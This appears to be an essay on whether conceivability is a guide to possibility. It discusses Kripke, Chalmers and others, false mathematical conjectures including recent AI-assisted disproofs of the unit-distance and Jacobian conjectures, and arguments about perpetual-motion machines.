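Hale preferred to say that the sceptic imagines people *believing* that someone has found a counterexample. The sceptic pictures shocked mathematicians, calculations that seem to confirm it, and Wiles reluctantly admitting that his proof must contain a mistake. All of this could happen even if the theorem is true. Similarly, Wright may have imagined only strong but misleading evidence that he came from another planet.

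These are plausible descriptions of what somebody might imagine. But Hale prefers the cautious description of the Superman story because a different origin is impossible. If it were possible, Hale would let Wright say that he had imagined finding out about it. Wright objects to this way of deciding what someone has conceived. If we must know whether *P* could be false before we can say whether someone has conceived of its being false, then conceiving cannot help us find out whether it could be.

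### Imagining the impossible itself

All these explanations assume that a person who seems to imagine something impossible must really have something else in mind. Soames and Yablo deny this.

Soames (2005), in *The Philosophical Significance of The Kripkean Necessary Aposteriori*, treats a possible state of the world as a very detailed property that the whole universe might have. A desk has some properties and could have had others. There are also properties it could not have had, although people may be able to conceive of it having them. Soames says the same of the universe. There are complete states it could not have been in, although we can conceive of it being in them and cannot rule them out by reflection alone. Chalmers objects to views like this because they need "impossible worlds". But on Soames's account, an impossible world is just a property that the universe could not have had,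 which does not seem very mysterious.

Soames illustrates this with the desk in his office. Someone who has never seen it can suppose that it is mahogany, oak, or even metal, and what is possible for the desk depends on which supposition is true. If the desk is mahogany, it could have had a different stain but could not have been oak. If it is oak, it could not have been mahogany. Each of these systems of possibilities is coherent, and people have to examine the desk to find out which one is real. Until they do, they may well think something is possible when it belongs only to one of the other systems.

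Yablo's account relies on a distinction between what could have *been* and what could have *turned out* to be the case. Water could not have been XYZ, but it could have turned out to be XYZ, and people mistake the second possibility for the first. Here Yablo directly disagrees with Kripke, who held that, strictly speaking, the wooden table could not have turned out to be made of ice.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Yablo has also counted as conceptually possible a town whose barber shaves exactly those residents who do not shave themselves. It is hard to see how such a town could have turned out to exist, since the barber would shave himself if and only if he did not.

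Soames's account avoids this problem because it counts a state as epistemically possible only if people need empirical evidence to rule it out, and nobody needs such evidence to rule out the barber. This requirement also means that the account covers only some of the cases. It applies to Wright's Superman story, because nobody can discover his own parentage by reflection, but not to the sceptic about Fermat's theorem, because a proof can rule out the counterexample without empirical evidence.

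Yablo has a more general explanation than Kripke's, which is that the person has failed to realise something. Hammurabi, the king of Babylon, could conceive of Hesperus existing without Phosphorus because he did not know that they were the same planet. The sceptic about Fermat's Last Theorem has failed to realise that Wiles' proof is sound. Neither explanation requires us to find a real possibility that the person has mistaken for the impossible one.

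### People who know better

Someone who has read Kripke may accept that water is necessarily H2O and still find that it seems possible for water to be XYZ. She knows about fool's water, a watery liquid that is not water, and says that she does not mean it. Suppose she says, "I know that water could not be XYZ, but it still seems possible." If we interpret her as talking about some watery liquid throughout, she is saying that a watery liquid could not be XYZ, which she does not believe. If we interpret only the second half of her sentence that way, we need to explain why she changes the subject without noticing.

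Kripke's explanation has a similar difficulty with someone who thinks that *any* wooden table could have been made of ice. This claim is about all wooden tables, so it doesn't help to say that the person has confused one table with another that looks like it.

Kripke's explanation also treats mistaken beliefs about possibility differently from other beliefs. People who say that John McCain could have won the 2008 election are thinking of McCain, not of a man who resembles him, and Kripke insists on this for true beliefs about possibility. In *The Illusion of Contingency and the Argument for Dualism*, deRosset (2011) asks us to imagine telling a man who thinks Obama is a robot that his belief is really about someone else who looks like Obama. Nobody would accept this. deRosset concludes that an explanation of a modal illusion should be acceptable to the person who has the illusion.

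That may be too strict, because people often do not know why they make a mistake. But the person who has read Kripke knows all about the supposed confusion, so it is reasonable to expect her to agree.

An account that distinguishes two senses of "possible" explains this case better. The well-read person knows that water could not have been XYZ, but it still seems possible to her because reflection alone does not rule it out. This explanation is also incomplete, because the appearance may remain even if she knows about the two senses.

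It is also unclear how common such people are. Yablo thinks that people who learn that water contains hydrogen no longer find water without hydrogen conceivable. If this is usually true, the well-read person is an exception and weaker evidence against Kripke than she first appears.

### Pain and zombies

The choice between these accounts matters most in the philosophy of mind. Physicalists hold that pain is some physical state, and philosophers usually call this state "C-fibre firing", after a type of nerve fibre, without much concern for whether the physiology is right. Kripke's argument against them goes roughly as follows:

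1. "Pain" and "C-fibre firing" are both rigid designators. So if pain is C-fibre firing, it could not have been anything else.
2. It seems possible to have pain without C-fibre firing, or C-fibre firing without pain.
3. There is no substitute that could explain this appearance away.
4. So pain is probably not C-fibre firing.

Kripke supports step 3 by comparing pain with heat. Heat is the motion of molecules, though it seems that it could have been something else. People recognise heat by a sensation, and some other phenomenon could have caused that sensation, so there is a substitute in this case. *Bealer to Kripke, On Mental Properties* (Pereira, 2023) quotes Kripke as saying that people pick out pain "by its immediate phenomenological quality", meaning by how it feels. Anything that feels like pain is pain, so there is no "fool's pain" to confuse with it.

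Physicalists can look for a substitute on the other side of the identity. Perhaps people imagine pain together with misleading evidence that no C-fibres are firing. Wright thinks this fails. If we can conceive of C-fibres that really are inactive, rather than merely seeming so, we can add pain to what we are imagining, and Kripke's argument applies again. If we cannot conceive of that difference, we cannot do so for a great many other things either, and we can hardly ever learn what is possible by conceiving of it.

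Soames accepts that there is no fool's pain but attacks the step from 3 to 4. That step assumes that what we can coherently conceive is possible unless we are confused about what we are conceiving, an assumption very close to textbook Kripkeanism. Soames argues that Kripke cannot accept it. When Soames says "I came from a sperm and egg", he refers to himself directly, so he cannot have confused himself with a lookalike. If he sets aside what he knows about human reproduction, he can coherently conceive of having come into existence in some other way, but this is impossible on Kripke's own view of origins.

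If Soames is right, the argument about pain fails even though its first three steps may be true. He still thinks that pain probably isn't C-fibre firing, because creatures with very different bodies could presumably feel pain too.

Chalmers's argument about zombies is more elaborate. Let *P* be all the truths of microphysics, including the laws, and let *Q* be the claim that someone is conscious. "*P* and not *Q*" then describes a zombie world. Polcyn (2020), in *Does the Conceivability of Zombies Entail Their Possibility?*, sets the argument out in five steps:

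1. "*P* and not *Q*" is conceivable.
2. If it is conceivable, it is true in some possible world considered as actual.
3. If it is true in some world considered as actual, it is true in some world considered as counterfactual.
4. If it is true in some world considered as counterfactual, materialism is false.
5. So materialism is false.

A step like 3 would fail for "water is XYZ". Chalmers thinks that consciousness is different, since whatever feels like a conscious experience is one. (He makes an exception in case the deepest physical properties are themselves some form or basis of consciousness.)

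Yablo rejects step 2. He grants that a zombie world is conceivable but denies that it follows that some possible world fits the description. To understand "there are zombies", a person has to know what a world would need to be like for it to be true, but not whether any possible world is like that. Similarly, the sceptic about Fermat's theorem understands what a counterexample would be, though none is possible.

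Polcyn tries to explain how step 2 could fail. A concept from physics and a concept of a feeling might stand for the same property in every world considered as actual, although nobody could discover this by reflection. We use concepts from physics to describe things in theoretical terms, but we apply the concept of pain to a feeling we are having or recreating in imagination. Since we use the two concepts so differently, we should not expect to discover by reflection that they stand for the same thing. Polcyn admits that no uncontroversial examples of such a pair exist outside the debate about consciousness. Chalmers can fairly ask why this should happen only in the case of the mind.

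Yablo expects that someone will eventually discover something that makes zombies inconceivable, though he has no idea what. He compares zombies with the idea that one of two physically identical creatures could be alive and the other not, which was hard to fault before biochemists explained how living things move and breathe. The comparison makes his expectation reasonable, but it does not show that zombies are impossible.

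### Wright's later view

By 2018 Wright had stopped defending the Counter-Conceivability Principle in its original form. He accepts that people can clearly conceive of metaphysically impossible things. What we can conceive of depends on our concepts, but what is metaphysically possible depends on the nature of things, and a concept may leave out part of that nature. He concludes that conceiving is a guide to metaphysical possibility only when our concept of a thing is adequate to its nature.

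The ordinary concept of water does not include its composition, so people can clearly conceive of water that is not H2O, and we need not suppose that they are thinking of fool's water. Similarly, the concept that Wright expresses with "I" does not include who his parents were. Fermat's theorem is different because nothing is missing from the sceptic's concepts. The contradiction is too well hidden for someone with an ordinary grasp of those concepts to notice.

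Wright also allows that a concept may misrepresent a thing. People might then be unable to conceive of something that is in fact possible.

A physicalist can now say that our concept of pain, which comes from feeling it, leaves out the physical part of its nature. Wright admits that it is puzzling how pain could be both a feeling and a physical state, and he regards this puzzle as one form of the hard problem of consciousness. So his condition does not show that Kripke was wrong about pain. Kripke's argument requires that we can learn everything relevant about pain's nature from how it feels, which a physicalist denies.

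Wright still thinks that clearly conceiving of something is some reason to believe it is possible. He also suggests that we could treat things as possible until somebody gives a reason to think they are not. This is the opposite of Reid's rule, which puts the burden of proof on the person who claims to know that something is possible.

Wright's default is sensible for familiar matters such as who might have won an election. It is less convincing when people disagree about whether the concepts are adequate, as they might about a highly capable agent with an arbitrary goal. Our concepts of intelligence and of goals may leave out some connection between them that makes such an agent impossible. But a critic could say this about almost any two concepts, so he should give some reason to think one exists.

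## Mathematical conjectures that turned out to be false

A false mathematical conjecture is necessarily false. If some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, then it could not have been the sum of two primes, whatever the laws of nature are. Anyone who found the truth of a false conjecture conceivable was therefore conceiving of something impossible. People who think that water could have been XYZ can always say that this very liquid might have had another composition, but nobody can say anything similar about arithmetic. Mathematicians also largely agree that a proof or a counterexample settles whether a conjecture is true, so we can often be sure that there was an illusion.

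Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is still open. For example, 100 is 3 + 97, and computer searches have found no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸. But we can suppose that some even number with a few thousand digits is an exception without finding a contradiction. Both the conjecture and its negation are therefore conceivable, so anyone who infers that something is possible because it is conceivable will be wrong about one of them.

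Someone who says "Goldbach's conjecture could be false" may be expressing only ignorance. Bealer (2004), in *The Origins of Modal Error*, points out that this use of "could" no longer applies once somebody has adequate evidence either way, but that other uses still apply even after a proof. We can still say that Fermat's Last Theorem could be false because we are not completely certain of it, or because we can imagine finding evidence against it. None of these uses implies that the theorem really could have been false.

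Bealer adds that water could have turned out to be XYZ in a sense that does not apply to Fermat's theorem, because the whole numbers, unlike water, have no possible lookalikes.

### Four conjectures about whole numbers

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for any *n* above 2, it takes at least *n* *n*th powers to add up to another *n*th power. Two cubes would never add up to a cube, three fourth powers would never add up to a fourth power, and so on. The claim about cubes is true, and is a case of Fermat's Last Theorem. For fourth powers, *Euler's sum of powers conjecture* mentions an equation that Euler knew, 59⁴ + 158⁴ = 133⁴ + 134⁴. Each side equals 635,318,657, which is not a fourth power, so the equation is not a counterexample.

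The conjecture survived for about two centuries. Then Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's conjecture on sums of like powers*, reported in two sentences that a direct search on a CDC 6600 computer had found four fifth powers that add up to a fifth power:

| Number | Fifth power |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14,348,907 |
| 84 | 4,182,119,424 |
| 110 | 16,105,100,000 |
| 133 | 41,615,795,893 |
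| Sum of the four | 61,917,364,224 |
| 144 | 61,917,364,224 |

Euler conjectured that, for any n above 2, it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power. The equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ disproves this for fifth powers. Euler could have checked it in a few minutes, but there are about 18 million ways to choose four numbers below 144, too many to try by hand. In the 1980s Noam Elkies found that the conjecture also fails for fourth powers. The smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. Nobody knows whether the conjecture fails for sixth or higher powers.

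Euler's conjecture had little support beyond the case of cubes and the lack of a known exception. George Pólya's conjecture of 1919 had far more numerical support. Pólya counted prime factors with repetition, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He conjectured that, for every n from 2 onwards, the numbers from 1 to n with an even number of prime factors do not outnumber those with an odd number. Of the numbers from 1 to 20, for example, eight have an even number (including 1, which has none) and twelve have an odd number.

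According to David Darling's *Pólya's conjecture*, people checked the conjecture for every number up to a million, and many mathematicians assumed it was probably true. It was also attractive because, as Ferguson (2007) explains in *Sign changes in sums of the Liouville function*, Pólya noted that the Riemann hypothesis would follow if the difference between the two groups eventually stopped changing sign. The Riemann hypothesis is an unproved claim about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how irregularly the primes are spread out.

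In 1942 Albert Ingham gave a reason to doubt Pólya's conjecture by showing that it would require exact numerical relations among those zeros, which nobody knew of any reason to expect. He also described a method for disproving the conjecture, and in 1958 Brian Haselgrove used it to prove that exceptions exist, though he could not name one. According to MathWorld's *Pólya Conjecture*, Sherman Lehman found the exception 906,180,359 in 1960, and Minoru Tanaka found the smallest one, 906,150,257, in 1980. At Lehman's number, the even group leads by only one. The million cases that people had checked were about a tenth of one per cent of the number needed to reach an exception.

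The next belief, that a certain estimate of the number of primes is always too high, had both a longer record and a theoretical argument in its favour. As a young man, Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that about one in log *x* of the numbers near *x* is prime, where "log" is the natural logarithm. Adding up these densities gives an estimate, called li(*x*), of how many primes there are up to *x*. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and li(*x*) is too high by about 130. There are 50,847,534 up to a billion, and li(*x*) is too high by about 1,701. It was too high in every table anyone had made.

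Bernhard Riemann's 1859 work explains why li(*x*) tends to exceed the number of primes up to *x*. In effect, li(*x*) estimates the number of primes plus half the number of squares of primes, plus smaller terms, so it should overshoot by roughly half the number of primes up to √*x*. It was natural to conclude that li(*x*) is always too high.

In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the logarithmic integral li(*x*), an estimate of the number of primes up to *x*, is too low infinitely often. Its error combines a steady overshoot of about √*x*/log *x* with infinitely many waves, one for each pair of zeros of the zeta function. The waves usually cancel to a large extent, but occasionally many of them peak together. Littlewood showed that the highest peaks reach at least some fixed multiple of √*x*/log *x* times log log log *x*. Since log log log *x* eventually exceeds any limit, the peaks must sometimes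 exceed the overshoot. However, log log log *x* grows so slowly that it is still only about 1.3 at *x* = 10¹⁹.

No one has found a specific *x* for which li(*x*) is less than π(*x*), the number of primes up to *x*. There is none up to 10¹⁹, but there is one somewhere near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. In 1933, Littlewood's student Stanley Skewes gave the first upper bound on where this must happen, e^(e^(e^79)), but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. The theoretical argument was right that li(*x*) tends to be the larger of the two, but it did not show that nothing could ever outweigh this bias. People who thought it did could not have discovered their mistake from a table of primes, because no table they could have made would have reached a counterexample.

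The Mertens conjecture is about a running total. A number counts as +1 if it is 1 or a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and 0 if some prime divides it twice. The total for the numbers from 1 to 10 is −1. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that the total up to *n* lies between −√*n* and √*n* for every *n* above 1. He had a table up to 10,000 and thought the claim very probable. Thomas Stieltjes had said in 1885 that he could prove a weaker version, with some fixed multiple of √*n* as the bound, but he never published a proof. Either version would have implied the Riemann hypothesis.

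There was some reason to doubt this conjecture too, because if the signs behaved like coin tosses, the total would usually be around √*n* in size but would eventually go well past that. Ingham's argument about the zeros also applied to Mertens's conjecture. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it. They calculated 2,000 zeros of the zeta function to about 100 decimal places, looked for a place where the largest waves nearly line up, and used this to prove that the total exceeds 1.06√*n* for infinitely many *n*.

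Nobody has found an *n* that violates the Mertens conjecture, despite searches up to 10¹⁶. But János Pintz showed in 1987 that one exists below *e* to the power 3.21 × 10⁶⁴. Hale thought that the sceptic about Fermat's theorem had no clear conception of a counterexample because the sceptic could not specify the numbers. Nobody can specify the number for Mertens either, yet a counterexample must exist. So a lack of detail in what we imagine is only weak evidence that it is impossible.

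These four conjectures are famous partly because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often mathematicians are wrong. Many conjectures with similar support turned out to be true, including Fermat's Last Theorem. But in three of the four cases, extensive and correct calculations supported the false belief, which is more evidence than people usually have when they merely find something conceivable. The calculations misled mathematicians because small numbers are not typical when the deciding quantity grows as slowly as log log log *x*.

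### Frege's sets

The smallest counterexample to Pólya's conjecture is 906,150,257, which is too large for anyone to have reached by hand. Gottlob Frege's mistake is harder to excuse this way, because the contradiction in his axioms takes only a few lines to derive.

Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from pure logic. One of the basic laws in his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893) implied that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that satisfy it. The condition "is a planet" gives the set of planets, for example. This seems obviously true. In 1902, when the second volume was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the following problem:

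1. Some sets are not members of themselves. The set of planets is not a planet, so it isn't one of its own members.
2. "Is a set that is not a member of itself" is a condition. By Frege's law, there is a set *R* of exactly the sets that satisfy it. So any set *x* is a member of *R* if and only if *x* is not a member of *x*.
3. *R* is itself a set, so we can put *R* in place of *x*. Then *R* is a member of *R* if and only if *R* is not a member of *R*.
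4. *R* either is or isn't a member of itself, and by step 3 each alternative implies the other. This is a contradiction, so there is no such set and Frege's law is false.

The barber who shaves exactly those residents who don't shave themselves produces the same contradiction, but nobody had reason to believe such a barber existed, whereas Frege had built a theory of numbers on his law. He had admitted in 1893 that any dispute over his system would be about this law, yet he missed the problem for nine years. Russell found it only by thinking about Georg Cantor's proof that every set has more subsets than members, which conflicts with the idea of a set of everything. Frege hurriedly added an appendix with a weaker law, but Stanisław Leśniewski later showed that this law is inconsistent with there being more than one object.

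Bealer says that the axioms of naive set theory, which posits a set for every condition, still seem true to people who know they are false. He compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion. If he is right, Frege's law meets Byrne's stricter standard for a modal illusion, though the example of the square and its diagonal may not.

Bealer regards such appearances as evidence that further reasoning can overturn. He thinks those about general principles are much less reliable than those about concrete cases. Frege's law fits this well, since it covers every condition and is true of the ordinary ones. The same could be said of Pólya's conjecture, which was true of each number he checked.

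### Two disproofs from 2026

Such mistakes have persisted into the computer age. In 2026, AI systems helped disprove two well-known conjectures within about two months of each other.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With four points the answer is five, which we get by joining two equilateral triangles along a side. For large *n*, Erdős used a square grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts these pairs one unit apart. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, and Erdős used them to make the number of pairs grow slightly faster than *n*.

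He conjectured that nobody could do much better. More precisely, for any ε > 0, the number of pairs would stay below *n*¹⁺ᵋ once *n* was large enough. The best upper bound proved so far is much weaker, a constant multiple of *n*⁴ᐟ³.

An internal model at OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof, which they had checked themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). We can think of the points of Erdős's grid as numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The disproof replaces these with increasingly complicated number systems, which contain far more numbers at a distance of exactly 1 from zero. The resulting sets of *n* points have at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs of points at a distance of exactly 1, for some fixed δ above 0.

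In the nine mathematicians' version, δ is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed δ above 0 is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. One of the nine, Will Sawin, soon raised the exponent to 1.014114, as Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This version assumes two earlier theorems without proving them.

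In the reflections that Alon and colleagues published with the proof, Timothy Gowers explains why he had believed the unit-distance conjecture. If no distance occurs more than about *n*¹⁺ᵋ times, then the roughly *n*²/2 pairs of points must include at least about *n*¹⁻ᵋ/2 different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had more or less proved this consequence, so Gowers expected that someone would eventually prove the conjecture as well, although a false statement can also have true consequences. He had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

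Thomas Bloom adds that Erdős consistently said the conjecture was true, so most of the effort probably went into proving it. To find the counterexample, a mathematician would have had to ignore Erdős's opinion, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant number theory well. By contrast, the model's instructions required a complete solution to either prove or disprove the conjecture, according to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*. If Gowers and Bloom are right, the long failure to find a counterexample was weaker evidence for the conjecture than it seemed, because hardly anyone was looking for one.

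The other conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*. The *Jacobian determinant* of a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map, its determinant must be the same non-zero number everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the converse is true, and the claim that it is became known as the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is appealing because a map with a constant non-zero determinant does not fold or crush space near any point, so one might think that it never sends two points to the same place.

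*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) cites earlier proofs that the conjecture holds in any number of dimensions for polynomials of degree at most 2, and in two dimensions for degrees up to 100. In 1998, Stephen Smale included the conjecture in his list of problems for the next century. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner both claimed proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors.

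On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's language model Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it in full. The new coordinates are:

- *f* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *g* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
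- *h* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Substitution confirms this for the first two points. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term vanishes except the *z* in *f*. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2, so *f* = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, *g* = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and *h* = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

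Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that other people had verified the result by the next morning. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, then found a way to derive it by hand. He explains in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that no coordinate of a reversible polynomial map can be a product of simpler polynomials. Alpöge's *h* is such a product, since *x* divides it. Van den Essen therefore started from a similar polynomial, *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z*, and looked for two others to go with it, making the simplest choice he could at each step. He ended up with essentially Alpöge's map. He already knew that a counterexample existed and what part of it looked like, but his calculation uses only mathematics that was available in 1939.

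Gao also explains why the intuitive argument fails. The determinant condition controls what the map does near each point, but it does not prevent a point's preimage, meaning a point that the map sends to it, from going to infinity as the target point moves. The number of preimages can therefore change from place to place without any folding. Sergey Pinchuk had already given reason to doubt the conjecture by constructing a polynomial map of the ordinary plane that doesn't fold near any point and still sends different points to the same place, although its determinant is not constant.

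The conjecture also fails in every higher dimension, because we can extend the counterexample by leaving the extra coordinates unchanged. It remains open in two dimensions, as *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) notes.

### Chalmers's reply

A defender of Hume's principle can deny that anyone really conceived of these impossibilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Chalmers's 1996 version of this reply. He allows that Goldbach's conjecture and its negation are both conceivable "in some sense", but not in the sense that matters to him. If the conjecture is true, someone who claims to conceive of its being false is only imagining a world where mathematicians mistakenly *announce* that it is false. Hale says much the same about Wright's Fermat sceptic.

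Chalmers later distinguished several kinds of conceivability. A claim is *negatively* conceivable if we can't rule it out by reflection, and *positively* conceivable if we can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true. The negation of Goldbach's conjecture is only negatively conceivable, at least for now. Philosophers who argue from thought experiments nearly always mean the positive kind, so Chalmers thinks the conjecture was never a strong counterexample to their method.

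Chalmers also distinguishes what is conceivable at first sight from what is *ideally* conceivable, meaning that no better reasoning could undermine it. His example is a story about infinitely many grim reapers. Reaper 1 will kill you at 1 pm if you are still alive, reaper 2 at 12:30, reaper 3 at 12:15, and so on, each halving the time after noon. You are alive just before noon, and nothing else can kill you. Each reaper is easy to imagine, and it seems that they could all exist together. But you can't survive to any moment after noon, because infinitely many reapers would have tried to kill you by then. And no reaper can kill you, because a later-numbered one would have done so first. So the story is not ideally conceivable, and Chalmers needs only the claim that ideal conceivability guarantees possibility.

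The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the remark about announcements misdescribes most people who are wrong about mathematics. A mathematician who makes an error believes the falsehood itself, rather than imagining colleagues announcing it. This seems right about the people in this section. Mertens was thinking about the numbers in his table, and Frege was thinking about sets.

Chalmers has a better answer for these people. He says a mathematical claim would be true or false whatever else was going on, so the details of an imagined situation hardly matter to it. Someone with good reason to accept the claim can therefore regard any situation as one where it is true. On this view, Frege did positively conceive of a set for every condition, and better reasoning showed that he was wrong. Chalmers himself suggests Frege as a possible example, but he thinks it is very rare for a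 positive conception to survive serious reflection and still be mistaken.

By Chalmers's own standard, such cases may not be rare, at least in mathematics. The people who believed the Jacobian conjecture had proofs of special cases and an intuitive argument, and they reflected on it for 87 years. Chalmers could say that these reasons only made the conjecture likely and did not amount to conceiving of its truth, but then he would need to explain why Frege's reasons were different.

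These examples don't refute the principle about ideal conceivability, because better reasoning exposed each error. A counterexample would require a mathematical truth that no possible reasoner could discover. Goldbach's conjecture might be one. If it is false, some even number is an exception, and a long enough calculation would reveal it. So if no reasoning could settle the conjecture, it must be true. Its negation would then be impossible, although no reasoning could rule it out. Chalmers replies that nobody has shown that such truths exist. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, but a better reasoner might know those truths by using further axioms.

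## Perpetual-motion machines

A perpetual-motion machine would do useful work forever without fuel or any other supply of energy. People who believed in such machines were wrong about how matter behaves as well as about mathematics, and it took centuries of building and measuring to find this out.

### The overbalanced wheel

The classic design is a wheel with weights around its rim that shift outwards on one side and inwards on the other. Jenkins (2013), in *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man*, traces the idea to the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II in the twelfth century. Around 1640, the Marquess of Worcester devised a version in which the weights on the right always hang further from the axle than those on the left. A weight turns a wheel more strongly the further out it hangs, so Worcester expected the right side to keep turning the wheel. He said he had shown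 such a wheel to King Charles I but avoided saying that it had worked.

The design is persuasive because everybody knows that weights fall and that a longer lever is stronger. A drawing shows the wheel in one position, where the right side has more leverage, and viewers naturally assume that nothing important changes as the wheel turns. They can also easily focus on a weight going down on the right and forget the work needed to raise it again.

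Suppose that a one-kilogram weight is 1 metre from the axle on its way down and half a metre from it on its way up and, for simplicity, that it moves outwards at the very top of the wheel and inwards at the very bottom. Gravity does about 9.8 joules of work on the weight for every metre it falls, and the wheel has to supply the same amount for every metre it rises.

| Stage | Change in height | Work done by gravity |
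|---|---|---|
| Moves outwards at the top | up 0.5 m | −4.9 J |
| Goes down on the right | down 2 m | +19.6 J |
| Moves inwards at the bottom | up 0.5 m | −4.9 J |
| Goes up on the left | up 1 m | −9.8 J |
| Full turn | none | 0 J |

The inventor noticed that the descent on the right yields twice the energy that the climb on the left requires, but the two short shifts use up the whole difference.

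In a real design the weights swing out and in at other points, but this cannot change the total work gravity does over a full turn. Gravity's work on a weight depends only on its overall descent, and after a full turn each weight is back at its original height. The wheel therefore gains no energy from gravity and loses a little to friction on each turn. If the weights push the wheel clockwise in some positions, they must push it anticlockwise in others, so it rocks back and forth and comes to rest.

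In 1721 John Desaguliers, the Royal Society's curator of experiments, read a paper along these lines, *Remarks on some attempts made towards a perpetual motion*. In Jenkins's summary, a device driven only by gravity has to keep lowering its centre of mass to speed up or overcome friction, and a turning wheel cannot keep doing that.

The argument needs only one fact about nature, that gravity pulls a weight down with the same force whenever it passes a given point, and the rest is geometry. Someone who accepts that fact and still expects the wheel to turn forever has contradictory beliefs without noticing it, as does someone who believes that a small enough unit will evenly divide both the side and the diagonal of a square.

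### Stevin's chain

In 1586 the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin used the impossibility of perpetual motion to work out how strongly a weight pulls along a slope. He imagined a triangular prism lying on its side, with two slopes that meet at a ridge, one twice as long as the other. A closed chain of fourteen equal, evenly spaced balls hangs over the prism without friction. Four balls rest on the long slope, two on the short one, and eight hang underneath.

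1. Suppose that the four balls outweigh the two. Then the chain starts to slide down the long slope.
2. When every ball has moved up one place, there are again four balls on the long slope, two on the short one and eight underneath. The situation is the same as before, so the chain keeps sliding forever.
3. Stevin regarded this as absurd. The same reasoning shows that the chain can't slide the other way, so it doesn't move.
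4. The eight balls underneath hang in a symmetrical curve and pull equally on both ends of the rest. We can therefore remove them without upsetting the balance.
5. So the four balls on the long slope balance the two on the short slope, and each ball on the long slope pulls along it half as hard.

The pull along a slope equals the weight times the height of the slope divided by its length. If the ridge is at height *h* and each ball weighs one unit, the four balls on the long side pull with 4 × *h*/2 and the two on the short side with 2 × *h*/1, both of which equal 2*h*. Four balls seem as if they should pull harder than two, just as the weights on the longer arms seem as if they should turn Worcester's wheel.

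Stevin assumed, rather than proved, that perpetual motion is impossible, and derived his law of the inclined plane from that assumption. The assumption needs some care, because without friction a chain that somebody had pushed would slide forever. But Stevin could reasonably call a chain absurd if it started by itself and kept gaining speed, since it could drive a mill without any source of power. His law turned out to be correct, which gives the assumption some support.

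### How a detailed conception went wrong

Some people who thought carefully about mechanics did not share Stevin's assumption. In the 1710s Willem 's Gravesande, a professor at Leiden, argued that gravity could drive a machine forever. His argument depended on a dispute about which quantity moving bodies conserve. Descartes had said it was mass times speed, and Leibniz, following Christiaan Huygens, said it was mass times the square of the speed.

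The speed a body gains in a fall is proportional to the square root of the height, so if a fall of one foot gives a body one unit of speed, it needs two units to rise four feet. 's Gravesande imagined a body of unit mass that descends four feet in four one-foot drops and passes all its motion to the machine after each drop. On Descartes' measure, the machine collects four units and returning the body to the top takes two, which leaves two for useful work. On Leibniz's measure, the machine also collects four units, but returning the body takes 2², or four, so nothing is left.

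Jenkins points out that Leibniz had already used this connection in the opposite direction. Leibniz took it for granted that a perpetual-motion machine was absurd and concluded that Descartes' measure was wrong, while 's Gravesande accepted Descartes' measure and concluded that the machine was possible. Neither made a mistake in reasoning. 's Gravesande then dropped weights into wax and soft clay and measured the dents. The results convinced him that Leibniz was right, and he withdrew his argument in 1722.

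This case is a problem for the idea that conceiving of something in enough detail will reveal any hidden impossibility. 's Gravesande had worked out mutually consistent heights, speeds and surplus. He had one false belief about nature, and further reflection on the machine would not have exposed it.

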